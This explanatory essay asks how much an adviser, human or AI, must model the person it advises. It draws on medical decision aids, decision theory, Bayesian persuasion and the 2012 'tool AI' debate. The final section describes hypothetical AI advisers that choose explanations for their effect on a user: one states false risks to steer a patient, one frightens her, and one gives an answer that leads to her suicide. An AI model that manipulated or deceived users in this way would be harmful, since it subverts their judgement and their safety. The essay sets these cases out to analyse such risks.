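# Does useful advice require a model of the person being advised?

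## What an adviser can know about the person it advises

Advice is information or a recommendation that an adviser gives to a decision-maker, who then makes the choice. Some advice is the same for everyone, such as a bus timetable. Other advice depends on who is asking, and a family solicitor may choose every sentence with one client in mind. *Tailoring* means changing the content or presentation of advice to fit the reader. Researchers in medicine, economics, psychology and computer science have asked how much tailoring helps and how much an adviser has to know about a person to do it. Chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, have made tailoring easier. They have also added to an old worry that an adviser can use what it knows about a person to steer her as well as to help her.

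Suppose a 74-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and so raises the risk of a stroke. She needs an anticoagulant, a medicine that slows clotting, and must choose between warfarin and apixaban. Warfarin requires regular blood tests and some care over food. Apixaban requires neither, but she must remember to take it twice a day. Both make bleeding more likely.

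She might get a printed leaflet, such as Vale of York CCG's *AF Patient Decision Aid* (2016), which a local body of the English health service gave to patients with her condition. It gives every reader the same list of medicines and the same statement that the choice is the patient's. She might instead ask a doctor who has known her for twenty years, or a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask the company's chatbot health questions each week, and users in the United States can now let it draw on their medical records and the data from their phones.

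All of these advisers could start from the same medical guidance. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, tells doctors to offer a direct-acting anticoagulant, such as apixaban, to people who score 2 or more on a standard scale of stroke risk, taking the risk of bleeding into account. A woman of 74 scores 2 on age and sex alone. So the guideline favours apixaban before anyone has asked her a question, although NICE also wants her preferences to guide the choice. Her score is a fact about her body, and an adviser could have her age, her kidney function and all her prescriptions and still have no *human model* of her, meaning a representation of what she believes, wants or will do.

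### Beliefs, wants and misreadings

Suppose the woman believes that she can stop the tablets once her heartbeat settles, as people do when an illness passes. "Take one tablet twice a day" is then correct advice that fails within a month, because the doctor didn't know he also needed to tell her to keep taking them after her heartbeat settled.

Such beliefs can be very common among patients. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, cite an American study of people with stable heart disease who had a planned procedure to widen a narrowed artery. Nearly 90% believed the procedure would reduce their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not. If a cardiologist truthfully tells such a patient that the procedure can ease chest pain, the patient may agree to it because they also expect it to reduce that risk, even though the cardiologist never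 said it would.

A doctor can be right about the biology and still give the wrong advice by misjudging what the patient wants. Mulley and colleagues call this a preference misdiagnosis. In their example, Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer, accepts her doctor's advice to have the breast removed. She later learns that a friend chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first. Susan would have chosen the same had she thought it through. Nobody corrects the error, because only Susan can see it. The survey figures they quote suggest that doctors often misjudge what patients want. Doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did.

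Better averages would fix only part of this problem. A doctor who replaced the 71% with the 7% would be right about most patients but wrong about the one in fourteen for whom keeping the breast comes first, which is why the three warn doctors never to assume that a patient is "average". The harm from a wrong guess also depends on the medical options. *Dual equipoise shared decision making* describes the researcher John Wennberg's distinction between effective care, where strong evidence favours one treatment, and preference-sensitive care, where two or more approaches are valid and the best one depends on how the patient values the risks and benefits. If one option is far better for nearly everybody, an adviser who doesn't know what the patient wants may do little harm.

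Finally, an adviser might know what the person will misread. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the standard example. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Although both statements give the same information, a patient with accurate beliefs and settled wants could choose differently depending on which one her surgeon used.

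An adviser can ask the woman what she wants, such as whether she minds blood tests, but she cannot say in advance which sentence she will misunderstand. The adviser has to predict the misunderstanding, or check for it afterwards by asking her to explain the advice in her own words.

### Theory of mind and five degrees of modelling

Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and wants to others, and to predict behaviour from them, *theory of mind*. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They chose the word "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. In their experiment, a chimpanzee watched videotapes of a person in difficulty, such as an actor stuck in a locked cage, and then consistently picked the photograph that showed a solution, such as a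 key. Premack and Woodruff proposed that the animal understood what the actor was trying to do, but it might have picked the key merely because it had learnt that keys go with locks. Similarly, an adviser, human or machine, could say the right thing to the right person from learnt associations, without understanding what that person wants.

Predicting people is a different skill from changing them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) builds a persuasion task around the second skill, which it calls *planning theory of mind*. This means using a model of someone's beliefs and wants to choose what to say or do to change them.

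How much an adviser needs to know about the reader depends on how closely it models them, which can range from not at all to sentence by sentence.

| Degree | What the adviser uses | Everyday example | Theory of mind needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No model of the reader | A kitchen thermometer | None |
| 1 | A model of the typical reader, at the design stage | A motorway sign well ahead of the exit | The designer's, once |
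| 2 | Facts the person states | A pharmacist who asks about allergies | Enough to know which questions matter |
| 3 | An inferred profile of the individual | A bookseller who guesses a regular's taste from past purchases | Inference of unstated beliefs or wants |
| 4 | A prediction of how particular words will affect that individual | A parent who says "I bet you can't finish that" to one child and never to her brother | Planning theory of mind |

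The word "impersonal" obscures the difference between the top two rows. An *impersonal analysis* is a report, such as the York leaflet, whose content and presentation are the same whoever reads it. The leaflet's writers still needed theory of mind to decide which facts a patient would look for and which words she would know, though no further theory of mind is needed to advise her when she picks it up.

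With stated facts (degree 2), the patient supplies most of the information about herself. Mayo Clinic's *Anticoagulation Choice*, a tool that doctor and patient can use together, asks which issue she would like to discuss first: bleeding, the daily routine, reversing the medicine's effect, cost, or diet and interactions with other medicines. A patient who picks diet has told the doctor something she cares about, so nobody has to infer it. Similarly, in AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* (2026), doctors including Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, recommend giving a chatbot as many details as possible. The method's weakness is that a patient can only state what she knows to be relevant. The woman who plans to stop her tablets early will not mention the plan, because she sees nothing odd in it.

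Stated facts can easily lead to an inferred profile (degree 3). If a record shows that a patient collected her last prescription two weeks late, a doctor or a chatbot might guess that she forgets her evening tablets. OpenAI says that by default ChatGPT asks permission before it uses connected medical records, and that it can form memories from past health conversations to personalize later ones. Permission to read a record is different from permission to draw conclusions from it, though a patient may well grant both with one tap.

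Even choosing words by their predicted effect (degree 4) may not require theory of mind, although the table makes it look as if it does. A program that tries many versions of a message and keeps whichever gets the most people to click has a human model, since it predicts what people will do, but it need not attribute beliefs to anyone. So the claim that good advice "requires theory of mind" could mean that a designer once needed some imagination, that the adviser must ask sensible questions, that it must guess at what the person has not said, or that it must foresee her reaction to each phrase. Someone can reasonably accept one of these claims and reject the next.

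### Uptake, understanding and decision quality

Studies of advice also differ in what they count as success. *Uptake* is how often people follow the advice, whether or not it is right. *Understanding* is what people know after receiving it. *Decision quality* is how good the resulting choice is, judged by the decision-maker's own aims or, where a question has a right answer, by the facts.

Uptake is the easiest to measure and the easiest to misinterpret. Suppose that, of 100 patients like the woman above, 60 would want apixaban if fully informed and 40 would want warfarin. The clinic recommends apixaban to all of them. With a plain leaflet, 55 of the 60 take it, and so do 10 of the 40. Uptake is 65, and 85 patients (55 plus 30) have the medicine that suits them. When the clinic replaces the leaflet with a frightening letter about strokes, 58 of the 60 take apixaban and so do 32 of the 40.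 Uptake rises to 90, but the number of patients with the medicine that suits them falls to 66 (58 plus 8).

Mulley and colleagues describe a British randomised trial on treatment for abnormal menstrual bleeding. In ordinary care, 48% of women had surgery, compared with 38% of those who received a decision aid (a tool that sets out the options with their risks and benefits) and an interview to clarify what they wanted. Mulley and colleagues interpret the difference as patients changing their minds once they were well informed, though a surgeon who judged by uptake would see it as a failure. The drop alone cannot prove that the women who declined surgery chose better, since that would require comparing each woman's choice with her own priorities.

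Some researchers check whether patients received the treatment they preferred. *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement* reports a trial with patients who had severe arthritis of the hip or knee. Patients answer five factual questions, such as how many people in 100 have less hip pain after a hip replacement, and those who score above 60% count as well informed. They also state whether they prefer surgery, and the researchers compare that preference with the treatment each patient received. A patient counts as having made a good decision only if she is well informed and received the treatment she preferred. A patient who is unsure of her preference counts as mismatched.

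This is a much better measure than uptake, but it doesn't show whether the doctor changed what the patient wanted, because patients answer a week after the consultation. If the doctor talked a patient into wanting surgery, and she then had surgery and could answer the factual questions, her decision would score as a good one.

A patient may feel thoroughly informed and still get most of the five questions wrong. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* counts feeling informed, along with recognizing that there is a decision to make, as part of the quality of the decision-making process, and treats the quality of the choice as something to prove separately.

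### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Rational persuasion is the fair kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of AI, describes it as influence through honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) classes manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that subverts the target's reasoning.

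Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Some define it as hidden influence, others as trickery, and others as pressure that stops short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes problems with each definition. Nagging, for example, can be manipulative without being hidden or a trick. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary, only cases that more or less resemble the clear ones.

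This matters for advice, as the surgeon with the two survival figures shows. She must use one figure or the other, or put one of them first, so any wording will influence the patient. Some defenders of gentle steering conclude that choosing the wording deliberately cannot be manipulative. Others reply that unavoidable influence doesn't justify deliberate influence, just as unavoidable jostling on a packed train doesn't justify shoving a rival out of the door. Both sides have a point. An adviser who knows nothing about a patient will still influence the patient by accident, but knowing about the patient lets the adviser do it on purpose.

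Knowing a person is not the same as manipulating them, however. A teacher who picks the one example that a particular pupil will grasp is working at degree 4, and few people would object. The frightening letter went to all 100 patients regardless of who they were, yet it scared 22 who were better suited to warfarin into taking apixaban.

So the question of whether useful advice requires a model of the person has to be narrowed to which degree of modelling an adviser needs, and for which outcome. The degree that gets the most patients to take a tablet may not be the one that leaves them understanding it, or the one that gets each of them the right tablet. It also matters at which degree the modelling becomes dangerous. If the danger comes only from tailoring the wording, a chatbot could hold a detailed profile of the woman with atrial fibrillation without harming her, as long as it never used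 the profile to choose its words. That safeguard would not protect her if the profile itself is the danger.

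## What formal theory says: when one report serves everyone

Under some conditions, an adviser needs no model of the reader. The American statistician David Blackwell worked out these conditions in the early 1950s. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), he asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for everyone who might use it, whatever they believe and want. He used *experiment* to mean anything that produces signals whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, such as a blood test or a doctor's letter.

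Suppose one laboratory reports a patient's kidney function as an exact number. A second laboratory takes that number and reports only "normal" or "poor", with an occasional typing error. The second report is a *garbling* of the first, because anyone who had the exact number could produce the second report by classifying the number and adding random errors.

Blackwell's theorem links this to the value of a report. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, states it as the equivalence of three conditions:

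- The second report is a garbling of the first.
- Any strategy that a person could follow with the second report, she could also follow with the first.
- Every decision-maker who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for taking in new evidence, does at least as well with the first report. This holds whatever her *prior* (what she believed beforehand) and however much she minds each kind of mistake.

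If the second report is a garbling of the first, a reader of the first can garble it herself and then do whatever she would have done with the second, so she can't be worse off. It is harder to prove that if the second report is not a garbling of the first, some possible reader would be better off with the second.

The definition used in *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) shows most clearly why the reader's prior doesn't matter. For any strategy based on the worse report, the better report allows one that does at least as well on average in *every* state of the world. A reader therefore does at least as well with the better report, whether they think a given state very unlikely or nearly certain.

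An adviser who reports everything she knows has given the best report she can, because any shorter or more tailored version is a garbling of it. For an ideal reasoner with unlimited attention, the full report is enough, and the adviser doesn't need to know who is reading.

The theorem helps much less when an adviser has to leave something out. Blackwell's ordering is partial, so many pairs of reports can't be ranked. A page about bleeding and a page about cost are not garblings of each other, so the theorem implies that each is the better page for some reader. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) measures the value of information differently and gets a looser condition than garbling, but it also leaves some pairs unranked. An adviser choosing between two short reports therefore usually needs some idea of who will read them.

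### The expert and the jurors

A forensic expert can follow Blackwell's advice by reporting a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the suspect was the source, divided by its probability if somebody else was. If the suspect's DNA matches a partial profile from the crime scene, and one person in 1,000 would match by chance, the ratio is 1 divided by 1/1,000, or 1,000. A juror multiplies the ratio by the odds she had already given that the suspect was the source, and the result is her new odds.

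Two jurors may start with very different odds that the blood is the suspect's. The first has heard other evidence that leaves the suspect and ten other people about equally likely, so her odds are 1 to 10. The DNA evidence multiplies them by 1,000, to 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. The second knows only that the suspect is one of 10,001 men in the town, so her odds go from 1 to 10,000 to 1 to 10, or about 9%. Both jurors have reasoned correctly from the same sentence, and the expert did not need to know either juror's starting odds. If the expert had said instead that the blood was almost certainly the suspect's, she would have mixed in a prior of her own, and the second juror could not have removed it.

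For yes-or-no questions like this one, the adviser can also compare two tests without knowing the jurors. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error, false matches and missed matches. If a new DNA test makes fewer of both than the old one, every juror should prefer it.

All this assumes that the jurors read the ratio correctly. The second juror might easily hear "the match is 1,000 times more likely if he was the source" as "it is 1,000 to 1 that he was the source", and be 99.9% sure when she should be 9% sure. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) analyses readers who depart from Bayes' rule and finds that information can harm those who overreact to it, because they may abandon a good choice on weak evidence. A reader who underreacts can only stick with her old choice for too long, so she is never worse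 off with a report than without one. But she may still do worse with a slightly more informative report than with a slightly less informative one.

The expert can address the misreading, for example by adding that about ten of the town's other 10,000 men would also match. To do this, she has to know how people commonly misread likelihood ratios, but she doesn't need to know anything about a particular juror. A model of the typical reader (degree 1) is enough.

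A report can also be complete and still miss what the reader wants to know. Blackwell's theorem covers any aim that depends on the facts the report is about, but someone has to choose those facts. Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation spends every winter with her sister, in a village three hours from the nearest clinic. A leaflet with every known figure on strokes and bleeding will not tell her that the regular blood tests warfarin requires could disrupt her winters, because its writers did not think of travel. They could try to imagine more kinds of reader, or someone could ask her about her circumstances.

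### Two medicines and one more fact

The assumption about attention matters most in practice, as an invented example shows. Anna and Ben must each choose between medicine A and medicine B. Three facts matter, and each has a score for how strongly it favours B over A. B is the better choice if the total is positive.

| | Pain relief | Avoiding a side effect | Cost | Total | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
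| Anna | −3 | +5 | −1 | +1 | B |
| Ben | −3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | A |

With all three facts, both choose correctly, as Blackwell would predict. But suppose that both already know about pain relief, will read only one more fact, and ignore whatever they haven't read. If the leaflet leads with pain relief, they learn nothing new, stay at −3 and choose A, which is wrong for Anna. If it leads with the side effect, Anna gets to +2 and chooses B, while Ben gets to −2 and chooses A, so both choose correctly after reading the same leaflet. Its writer had to know that patients tend to know about pain relief already and that some of them care a lot about the side effect, but not which patients those were.

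This won't always work. Suppose a third patient, Carla, cares little about pain relief (−1), minds the side effect somewhat (+2) and is short of money (−5). Her total is −4, so she should take A, but the leaflet that leads with the side effect brings her to +1 and she chooses B. A leaflet that leads with cost would get Carla to the right choice but leave Anna on A. No single order of facts serves both of them when each reads only one more. Asking each of them "Are you more worried about side effects or about the price?" is degree 2 and would serve both.

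Now suppose a salesman from the company that makes A reaches Anna first and tells her only that B costs more. She goes to −4 and stays on A. What he said was true, and he needed to know very little about her to say it, since the cost of B counts against it for all three patients and he could have told everyone the same thing. A perfectly rational Anna would wonder why he told her nothing else, but the Anna in this example does not.

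Forcing sellers to disclose everything in plain language may not help buyers, according to *Attention Manipulation* (2017), an economic analysis of firms competing for a buyer's limited attention. Full disclosure can backfire. And if the law requires firms to describe their products simply, they may make the products themselves more complicated, which can wipe out everything buyers gained from the rule.

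### When a well-meaning adviser holds something back

Anna and Ben read one more fact no matter what. Many economists instead assume *rational inattention*, meaning that people choose how much to read by weighing the effort against the benefit. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies such a reader with a well-meaning adviser who cares about the quality of the decision but not the effort it takes. It proves that full information is always best when there is only one issue to learn about. When there are several, the adviser can sometimes get a better decision by withholding some information, so that the reader spends his effort on the rest.

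In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), the same economists worked out a case with a teacher and an exam. The answer to each question is true, false or uncertain, and the student loses marks according to how far his answer is from the correct one. If he finds it fairly easy to pay attention, the teacher should present some of the true or false questions as uncertain. If he finds it fairly hard, she should present some of the uncertain ones as true or false. The right distortion depends on how hard the student finds it to pay attention and on what he believed before the lesson. A teacher who misjudges these may exaggerate when she should have played things down, so she needs a model of the student, unlike the expert who reports a likelihood ratio.

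Whether she is helping him is also debatable. If she had given the student everything, he could have ignored the same parts himself, so withholding material can never make him better off by his own reckoning, which counts his effort as well as his marks. It can only get him better marks by making him do more work than he would have chosen to do. A doctor might defend this by arguing that the patient's health matters more than an hour of reading, but the patient may disagree. Putting the side effect at the top of the leaflet is much easier to defend, because Anna can still read on and so loses nothing.

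### A prosecutor who has to know the judge

An adviser with his own interests may find it harder to do without a model of the person he advises. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagined a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the results honestly. The judge, who knows exactly how he designed the investigation, wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start from a 0.3 probability of guilt, and she convicts if hers reaches 0.5.

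Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits them all. If an investigation always finds the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. That produces 30 correct "guilty" results and 30 false ones. When the judge sees "guilty", she correctly concludes that the probability of guilt is 0.5, and convicts, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. She convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

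The judge gains nothing from this. She decides 70 cases correctly, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 of the innocent ones. She would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without hearing the evidence. Nobody has lied to her or exploited a flaw in her reasoning.

But the prosecutor's scheme works only if he knows what she believes. Suppose he runs the same investigation before a judge whose prior is 0.2. On seeing "guilty", she calculates

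0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 3/7) ≈ 0.37

and acquits. He gets no convictions at all, which is worse than if he had simply investigated honestly, because a full report would have convinced her in every case where the defendant was guilty. To steer her he would have to cut the false results to 1 in 4 of the innocent, which brings her to exactly 0.5. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study this situation more generally, with a persuader and a listener who start from different beliefs.

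The prosecutor also has to know what the judge wants. If she thinks convicting an innocent person is twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one, she will convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 2/3, so a result that brings her to 0.5 does not help him. Robertson analysed judges who weigh wrongful convictions more heavily and found that the prosecutor can gain even when the judge is extremely averse to them, but only if he does not underestimate her aversion.

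A rough idea of the judge may be enough, however. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a new prosecutor who does not know the judge's prior, only the public statistic that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors had all steered the judge as well as they could, half of those convicted were guilty and none of those acquitted were, which would put the prior at 0.2. He could play safe and design his investigation for a judge with that prior. If her prior is really 0.3, she still convicts in 47.5% of cases, which is less than the 60% he could have had but well above the 30% he would get by reporting honestly.

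Kamenica and Gentzkow deliberately gave the prosecutor someone hard to persuade. Kamenica (2019), reviewing the research that followed, defines persuasion in this tradition as using information to influence people who understand how it is generated and respond to it rationally. Steering such people requires knowing what they believe and want, and the three-proposal game that researchers built to test planning theory of mind requires the same kind of knowledge. Anna was much easier to steer. The salesman only had to mention one true fact and say nothing more, so an adviser without a model of the person isn't necessarily harmless.

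### Confidence scores and the doctor's own judgement

Many AI systems give a confidence score with each prediction, a single number that seems as impersonal as advice can be. Most researchers agree that the score should be *calibrated*, meaning that it should match how often the prediction is right. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even a perfectly calibrated score can leave a sensible person unable to make the best decisions. They were trying to explain why people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated scores.

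For example, suppose an AI reads scans and gives the probability that a patient will benefit from a treatment. The doctor sees the scan too, but she also knows the patient's history, which the AI doesn't have.

| AI's score | Doctor's own view | Patients | Number who would benefit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Doubtful | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| 60% | Confident | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| 80% | Doubtful | 20 | 4 | 20% |
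| 80% | Confident | 80 | 76 | 95% |

The score is perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 patients with a score of 60%, 60 would benefit, and of the 100 with a score of 80%, 80 would. The doctor's judgement is good too, because patients she is confident about benefit more often. But when the AI is fairly sure and she is doubtful, she usually doubts because she remembers an old injury that leaves the same shadow on a scan.

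If treating a patient needlessly is as bad as failing to treat one who would benefit, the doctor should treat whenever the chance of benefit is above 50%. Among patients she is doubtful about, that means treating those with a score of 60% but not those with a score of 80%. No sensible doctor would do that unprompted. If her trust in a prediction rises with its score, the best she can do is treat only the patients she is confident about, which is the right decision for 146 of the 200 patients, compared with 152 under the best possible policy.

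Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose aligning the AI's scores with the doctor's confidence. Scores are aligned if the true chance of benefit never falls when the AI's confidence and the doctor's confidence both rise or stay the same. One way to align them is *multicalibration*, which means calibrating the scores within each group, here each level of the doctor's confidence. When she is doubtful, the AI would now show her 56% and 20% in place of 60% and 80%. She treats everyone above 50% and gets 152 right. If a right decision earns one point and a wrong one earns none, an alignment error of α lowers the average points per decision by at most 2.5α.

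This is consistent with Blackwell, because an ideal reasoner who knew the whole table could reach 152 with the original scores. The doctor instead follows a reasonable rule of thumb, and the AI can improve on it only with information about how confident she was before she saw its score. She can report this, which makes this case degree 2, although the designers also need records of many past cases to work out how informative her doubt is.

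Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their result assumes a yes-or-no decision and outcome, people whose confidence falls into a few levels, and people who want the best average result. The proofs apply equally to a human adviser who gives confidence values. The paper's evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from a reanalysis of 15,063 predictions by 471 Americans on four tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or naming the city in a photograph. The cities task had the best-aligned scores and was the only one in which people with AI advice did better than the AI alone. But the tasks differ in many ways besides alignment, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez asked readers to treat the conclusion with caution.

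In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people play a card game. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a randomly picked card was red or black, saw a perfectly calibrated AI's confidence, and could then change the guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players saw. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The effect is large, but changing the cards also changed what the players knew, so it is hard to attribute all of it to alignment.

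A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its players saw cards drawn in the same way as the worst-aligned group, but the researchers had realigned the AI's scores. This cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, and players did better by about 2 in 100. The evidence was strong for players whose first guess had been right and weak for those whose first guess had been wrong. The gain is real but small, given that the adviser first needed data on 302 extra players. The researchers expect more from finer adjustments, but nobody has shown this yet.

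Alignment may matter more over time, because it can help a person learn faster when to trust the AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly she can do so. Without alignment, she may have to learn separately what to do for each combination of her own confidence and the AI's score. With 3 levels of confidence and 10 possible scores, there are 30 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only 3 cut-offs, one for each level of confidence, and go along with the AI when its score is above the cut-off. The points she loses while learning over T decisions grow at least as fast as √(30T) in the worst case without alignment, and no faster than about √(3T log T) with it. The proof assumes that she finds out the right answer after every decision, as a doctor does who starts antibiotics before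 the laboratory results come back. In tests on data from two studies with real participants, an algorithm did the learning, and it could still gain by assuming perfect alignment when the scores were only roughly aligned.

### How much do people read?

The result in the example of the two medicines depends on Anna reading exactly one more fact. If she reads two, she reaches +1 and chooses B whichever comes first, provided the leaflet leaves out what she already knows. The writer then needs no further model of her. If she reads none, the leaflet can't help her. Mathematics can establish what follows from each assumption about her attention, but not which assumption is true.

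The teacher has the same problem, since she must know how much effort attention takes for the student before she can decide what to play down. Economists disagree about where that effort goes. In the model by Lipnowski and his colleagues, the reader spends it learning about the world from the available data. In a rival model by Bloedel and Segal, he spends it working out what the adviser's message was. The first seems closer to the situation of a patient with a stack of medical studies, and the second to that of a patient with a confusing letter.

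A researcher can't settle the matter by looking at what people choose, either. A patient who takes medicine A may be like Ben, who read about the side effect and didn't much mind it, or like Anna, who stopped reading one line too soon. To tell which, the researcher has to find out what the patient read and understood, or change the leaflet and see whether her choice changes.

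## The argument over AI that only informs: Google Maps, explanations and human models

Some people who worry about very capable AI have proposed building it purely as an adviser. It would work out the consequences of each of a person's options and show them to her, and she would choose and act. If it could do this without a model of humans, it would have little ability to steer her. In 2012 the proposal started an argument over whether a machine can explain its findings to a person without predicting how she will react.

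### A planner that doesn't drive the car

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the proposal while assessing the Singularity Institute, a small research group concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or outdoes people at every kind of intellectual work. He discussed the idea in a phone call and six weeks of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought more highly of the institute than Karnofsky did (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

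Karnofsky wrote his system as a few lines of code. The program turns the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes. It goes through the possible actions, predicts the result of each, scores the results and reports the action with the highest score. He compared the last step to Google Maps, which shows a route, lets the user ask for a different road, and doesn't drive the car. He thought only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of people and computers at the time, and he treated reporting as a problem that software had already solved.

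Tallinn suspected that the system was safe only because it was weak at something important, such as programming or predicting people. Otherwise, he thought, it was really an oracle, a machine that can answer any question, and it seemed harmless only because Karnofsky was picturing it doing a narrow task. Karnofsky doubted that any machine could predict individuals precisely, since people can't predict a particular insect despite being far cleverer. But steering someone may take very little prediction, as in the example of the salesman who reached Anna first.

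In a May 2012 critique of the institute, Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent". A reader reposted this part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both start by calculating which action would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick anyone, since neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise anything, though it might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. He also thought that programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows in nearly all modern software.

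### What "explain to the user" involves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, responded the same year with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), which identified four parts of Karnofsky's program that had names but no explanation of how they worked.

A planner needs one part to understand what the user wants, another to predict the consequences of actions, and a third to find a good plan without checking every possible one. Even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's cube, where anyone can calculate exactly what a given sequence of turns will do, yet it took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any position. A planner's recommendations therefore depend partly on which plans its search finds easily, and not only on what the user asked for.

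The fourth part is the explanation. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend moving a pawn, but the full explanation was a tree of billions of possible continuations. A more powerful system might recommend a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, and no human could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could make and test the protein, but the user would have to trust the system until the results came back. Yudkowsky expected that after a few such answers, the designers would require plans to be understandable.

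Yudkowsky thought the trouble would start with the word "understandable", because a program needs a precise version of it. In his attempt at one, the program models the user and the world, predicts how closely the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and chooses an explanation on that basis. This is degree 4 on the scale of modelling. Karnofsky had described a display, but Yudkowsky's version of it would search for sentences that change the user's mind.

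Yudkowsky simplified an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, of how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells her that she will soon die and that nothing can prevent it. She kills herself. Her death gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the forecast was correct.

The forecast came true because she believed it. If designers score a system on whether the user's beliefs turn out to be accurate, it can score well by choosing words that make her beliefs match the facts, or words that change the facts to match her beliefs. Scoring it on how well things turn out for her would rule out the fatal answer, but Yudkowsky argued that it might then tell her something false whenever that would lead her to do what it rates as good. And if the score were her happiness, the system could raise it by talking her into taking drugs.

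In a milder, invented case, the choice of score changes what a patient reads. Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation has a 4 in 100 chance of a stroke this year without an anticoagulant. She believes that doctors exaggerate, so she halves every figure they give her. A program with this information can send her one of three letters.

| Letter | Is it true? | Risk she will believe | Chance that she takes the tablets |
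|---|---|---|---|
| "Your risk is 4 in 100" | Yes | 2 in 100 | 60% |
| "Your risk is 8 in 100" | No | 4 in 100 | 75% |
| "Without tablets you will have a stroke" | No | 50 in 100 | 95% |

The program won't send the true letter if its designers score it on either the accuracy of her beliefs or whether she takes the tablets. It sends the second letter if it is scored on her beliefs, because the false figure leaves her with the right one in mind, and the third if it is scored on the tablets.

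The designers could forbid false statements. The program might then write that her risk is 4 in 100 and, if true, that this figure already allows for doctors' tendency to exaggerate. Few people would object to that letter, although the program chose it by predicting her reaction. So a ban on falsehoods makes the accuracy score much safer, at least where somebody can check the statements. It helps less with the outcome score, since the program could still choose the most frightening true facts and leave out the rest. It also doesn't deal with forecasts that come true because people believe them. Designs such as Scientist AI, a proposed system that would make predictions without having goals of its own, are meant to avoid such forecasts.

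Yudkowsky did not say that any of these failures was certain. He concluded that an instruction to only make suggestions is still only an English sentence, and that someone has to turn it into a program before anyone can judge whether it is safe.

### Does every report have to predict its reader?

The problem with the letters arises only because the program can choose among three. If it always inserted the patient's risk into the same sentence, the woman would get the first letter and believe her risk was 2 in 100. That would be a poor result for her, but the program would not have chosen the sentence for its effect on her.

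Google Maps works in the same way. One reader of the 2012 exchange pointed out that a route planner doesn't predict how the user will react to its output. It scores routes by distance and traffic, then draws the best one in a style its designers chose beforehand. The designers had a human model, since they knew that drivers find a line on a map easier to follow than a list of coordinates, but that is degree 1. The drawing still affects people, and if thousands of drivers follow the same detour, they may jam it. But the program didn't choose the drawing to send them there, and Yudkowsky's worry is about reports that a system selects for their effects.

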